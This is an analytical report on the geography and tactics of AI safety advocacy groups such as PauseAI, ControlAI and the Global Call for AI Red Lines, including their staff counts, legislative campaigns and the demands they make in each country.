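| Good Ancestors | Australia | Australia | Not listed | Australian government |

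Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI after putting his job on hold, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The international foundation dates from February 2024, and Meindertsma chairs its three-member board. The national groups plan their own strategy and often have their own legal entity. Counting Spain, which PauseAI added later, its website lists groups in 12 countries, ten of them outside the United States and the United Kingdom. The list includes Nigeria and Kenya but no Asian country.

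PauseAI's protests are closer to the hubs than its board is. The single-site protests among its milestones took place in Brussels, at Bletchley Park during the 2023 summit, and outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's office in London. It has also coordinated protests in many countries at once, including in 13 countries before the Seoul summit.

The national groups differ greatly in size. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, is active in 20 American cities and asks volunteer leaders for 5 to 15 hours a week, according to its *Local Group Leader*. The British group costs about £100,000 a year to run, and its founder reports that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. *One year of PauseAI UK* adds that the international body funded the group only until mid-2026. Money from a Dutch foundation therefore paid for protests in London, although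 the foundation's donors may live anywhere.

ControlAI has fewer than 15 staff and concentrates on meeting legislators in person. It plans to open in every G7 country. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, campaigns but also advises institutions and does some technical research, so it is only partly an advocacy group.

### Counting advocacy staff by country

The dataset marks nine organisations as advocacy groups, with 79 FTEs between them. The table lists each group under its main location, as in the earlier recount of technical staff.

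| Main seat | Advocacy groups | FTEs | Share of advocacy staff | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Future of Life Institute, MIRI, Center for AI Safety, AI Futures Project | 25 | 31.6% | 61.3% |
| United Kingdom | ControlAI | 10 | 12.7% | 23.7% |
| Other countries | PauseAI (Netherlands), CeSIA (France) | 25 | 31.6% | 5.5% |
| No clear single seat | The Future Society, International AI Governance Alliance | 19 | 24.1% | 9.6% |

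On this count, advocacy is much more widely spread than technical research, largely because PauseAI accounts for 20 of the 25 FTEs in the other countries. Counting PauseAI among the groups with no clear base lowers the share outside the US and UK to 6 percent, about the same as for technical research. Keeping PauseAI in the Netherlands and counting The Future Society as European raises the share to 54 percent. Leaving both groups out gives 12 percent.

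PauseAI's figure of 20 FTEs is also doubtful. The newer copy of its website lists six people on the leadership team, including the head of the British group. If those six were its only full-time staff, the outside share would be 17 percent. The 20 may include national organisers or regular volunteers, but some of those people could be working in London or American cities.

It is also unclear which groups count as campaigns. The dataset classes Encode as a governance group, although it campaigns for legislation, and adding its seven FTEs would lower the outside share from 32 to 29 percent. Good Ancestors is missing from the dataset, and including it would raise the share. The count makes it likely that campaigning is less concentrated than technical research, but it covers too few groups to show by how much.

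### Why campaigns could spread further than laboratories

Technical groups depend on models, computing power and colleagues concentrated in the hubs. A campaign needs voters, legislators who will meet it, and someone who can argue in the local language. Every democracy has its own voters and legislators, so a campaign has a reason to open an office in Berlin even if all the researchers it relies on work in Berkeley.

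Campaigns also need few staff to start. One ControlAI employee met 100 Canadian legislators in about nine months, or roughly 11 a month, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. In Britain, about three staff held more than 160 meetings in 16 months, or between three and four a month each. The figures are not quite comparable, because one counts legislators and the other counts meetings, and the Canadian employee could use arguments already tried in London. Still, the method can evidently be used in another country without a large local office.

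Voters contributed less to ControlAI's British campaign than this account suggests. The group's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only about five to ten of the 125 signatures the campaign had gained by May 2026. Most of the rest came through meetings. A campaign of this kind needs somebody near the parliament more than a large local following, at least in its early stages.

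Recruitment, however, makes campaigns more likely to be based where research is. PauseAI's *National Groups*, a guide for new organisers, tells them to look for members in AI safety groups and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. New branches will therefore tend to appear first where people already discuss AI safety. A research hub can still have few campaigners. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy*, based on about 30 interviews, mainly in Britain, identified a shortage of work aimed at the public.

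### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In this campaign, a red line is a use or behaviour of AI that no government should permit. Two of the campaign's three organisers came from CeSIA in Paris and The Future Society, and the third, Mark Nitzberg, runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the United Nations in New York in September 2025 (CeSIA press release, 2025). The call asks governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

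More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its website shows portraits of 62 signatories besides the organisers. Of these, 23 have their main post in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and 32 elsewhere, while three are hard to place. Former politicians are counted under the country they served. France and Italy have six signatories each and China has four. Three come from Latin America and three from Africa.

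By this measure, the campaign's support is far more international than technical research. However, the organisers chose whom to approach and whom to display, and because they were addressing the United Nations, they had good reason to put a former president of Colombia or Ireland near the top. The portraits show that the call reached people well beyond the hubs, but they do not measure how much support it has in any country.

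The organisations are more varied still. They include PauseAI and Encode, but also the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication, Gambia Participates and Peace Movement Aotearoa in New Zealand. About a third are AI safety groups, including FAR.AI, Conjecture and small groups in Türkiye, Vietnam and Switzerland. Most of the rest work on other subjects. Z.ai is the only company on the list that builds frontier models. Senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals, which does not bind their employers. A campaign run largely from Paris could therefore recruit people inside the Californian companies without moving there.

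In the first six months, the organisers held six workshops in five countries, including in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris. They dealt with diplomats from more than 20 countries, and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, set up a subgroup on red lines. The campaign had hoped that the New Delhi summit in February 2026 would endorse some initial red lines. In its own account, the campaign mentions a workshop held during the summit but no endorsement.

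The organisers report that the same six subjects came up independently in every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. The same campaign convened or joined all six workshops, so its previous work probably influenced who came and what they discussed. This makes the overlap weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than it would be if different people had run the workshops.

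### ControlAI and legislators

ControlAI's campaign began in a hub and spread outwards. Since late 2024, its staff have approached British politicians they had no previous contact with and asked them to sign a statement about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed: 93 members of the Westminster Parliament and 32 from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Nearly half of the politicians who met ControlAI before taking a position later signed.

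ControlAI's rate of 94 parliamentarians a year is fast for a British campaign. Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature, gained the support of 246 in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. The comparison comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, who declare this as a conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft. The campaigns also made different requests, and signing a statement commits a politician to less than backing a particular bill.

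Some signatories went further, including the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who in March 2026 proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI that would ban the development of superintelligence, with fines or prison for offenders. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

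More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to pursue a treaty through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. It also rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

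On 30 November Burnham nevertheless promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda. He wants a "Manchester Compact" under which people keep control of AI, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* contains no ban on superintelligence. Burnham met the letter's request for a forum but not its request for a law.

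ControlAI may have helped to bring this about, but Burnham had other reasons. He cited a letter from the British AISI warning that AI capabilities could outpace human control, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Attackers had also used AI against the work and pensions ministry the week before. ControlAI's London base put it close to Parliament but gave it little direct access to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, by lgonza's count.

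The clearest result abroad is a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, which ControlAI (2026) attributes to its work. The witnesses included ControlAI staff, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, two leaders of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, whose laboratory is now in Montreal. Most of the witnesses it names came from the hubs, so the campaign reached Canadian legislators without needing local experts.

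### How demands differ between countries

| Campaign or bill | Where | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 12 countries | Pause frontier development until it is provably safe and under democratic control |
| ControlAI's statement | United Kingdom | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems |
| Sobel's bill | United Kingdom | A national ban on superintelligence and work towards a global one |
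| ControlAI's statement | Germany | An international agreement to prohibit superintelligence |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | International | Agreed prohibitions by the end of 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | United States | A ban, a pause until federal rules exist, and a new government department |

The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* contains the mildest of the group's demands, probably because of local politics. It asks the government to deliver on "its promise" of binding regulation, which the Labour Party had made before the campaign reached most MPs. Campaigners can hold a government to a promise more easily than they can persuade it to adopt a new policy. By September 2026 ControlAI was asking for a ban in Britain too, so some of the difference between countries came from timing.

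Having a German office changed who delivered ControlAI's demands more than it changed the demands themselves. One version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany first calls for the protection of Germans, then declares that "Canada should negotiate" an international ban. The sentence appears to be left over from the Canadian text.

British supporters added a local concern. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that Britain relied completely on American and Chinese models. She wanted serious investment in British AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence. Her concern is close to the worry about foreign dependence in the African agenda, even though Britain is one of the hubs, because a country can have many safety researchers and still rely on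 other countries' models.

Groups that campaign on present harms often avoid the safety label. The Paradigm Initiative in Nigeria and LAPIN in Brazil work on digital rights, which include privacy, free expression and protection from surveillance. Both signed the red lines call, as did India's Digital Futures Lab. The call gave them reasons to join, since it mentions disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations alongside engineered pandemics. Its examples of possible red lines include bans on mass surveillance and on AI systems that pass themselves off as human.

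Of these concerns, manipulation and child safety were among the six subjects the organisers reported from their workshops, but surveillance and unemployment were not. The organisers say they do not endorse any particular red lines, so a final list could still include those two. So far, digital rights groups have broadened the coalition more than they have added to its stated priorities. Counting all such groups would put a much larger share of advocacy outside the hubs, just as a broad definition of safety did for research papers.

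### Where open campaigning is difficult

PauseAI has no group in China, where a movement to halt AI development would face the political limits described earlier. Chinese scientists have supported similar ideas through expert meetings. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing that BAAI co-hosted, Andrew Yao joined Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in calling for red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan later signed the global call, as did BAAI and Zeng's Beijing institute.

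A Chinese institution can probably sign this call more safely than it could organise a protest. The text addresses all governments, criticises no particular country or company, and calls for international agreement, which Chinese leaders also say they want. It is therefore useful for cooperation but puts little pressure on Beijing. Readers cannot tell from a list of signatories whether an institution would challenge its government or agrees with official policy.

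Political restrictions cannot explain all the gaps. PauseAI also lists no group in Japan, South Korea or India, which allow public campaigning. A lack of organisers who work in the local languages, or of contacts in the movements PauseAI recruits from, may explain more there.

### Is there anyone to press?

PauseAI can gather a crowd in Nairobi or Prague, but politicians there cannot order OpenAI to stop a training run. A sceptic could conclude that campaigners should concentrate on California, where the companies are, and Washington, the seat of the government with the most power over them.

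Campaigners in the United States are close to the people they need to persuade, but they have not had much success so far. PauseAI has protested outside OpenAI's headquarters, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill in the table. The same week, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

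Campaigners elsewhere reply that their governments can influence companies indirectly, as the European Union does through its market. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, but it is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Dutch politicians have an unusual means of slowing the whole industry. ControlAI hopes enough countries will come to treat superintelligence like nuclear proliferation and use inspections and sanctions to prevent it.

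The organisers of the red lines call cite the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which smaller states and campaigners achieved although the largest military powers refused to join. These examples only partly support their argument. A country that joined the landmine treaty could destroy its own mines whatever others did, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, and the treaty has not removed their weapons. A ban on superintelligence without the United States would be more like the nuclear ban, unless its members controlled something that American developers need.

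Burnham's plan will face this difficulty because the United States belongs to the G20 and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The summit is planned for November 2027, almost a year after the red lines campaign's deadline. Pressure from outside the United States is therefore most likely to work where a government already controls a large market or an essential supply. Campaigners in other countries can help build a coalition, but they depend on governments with that leverage to make it effective.
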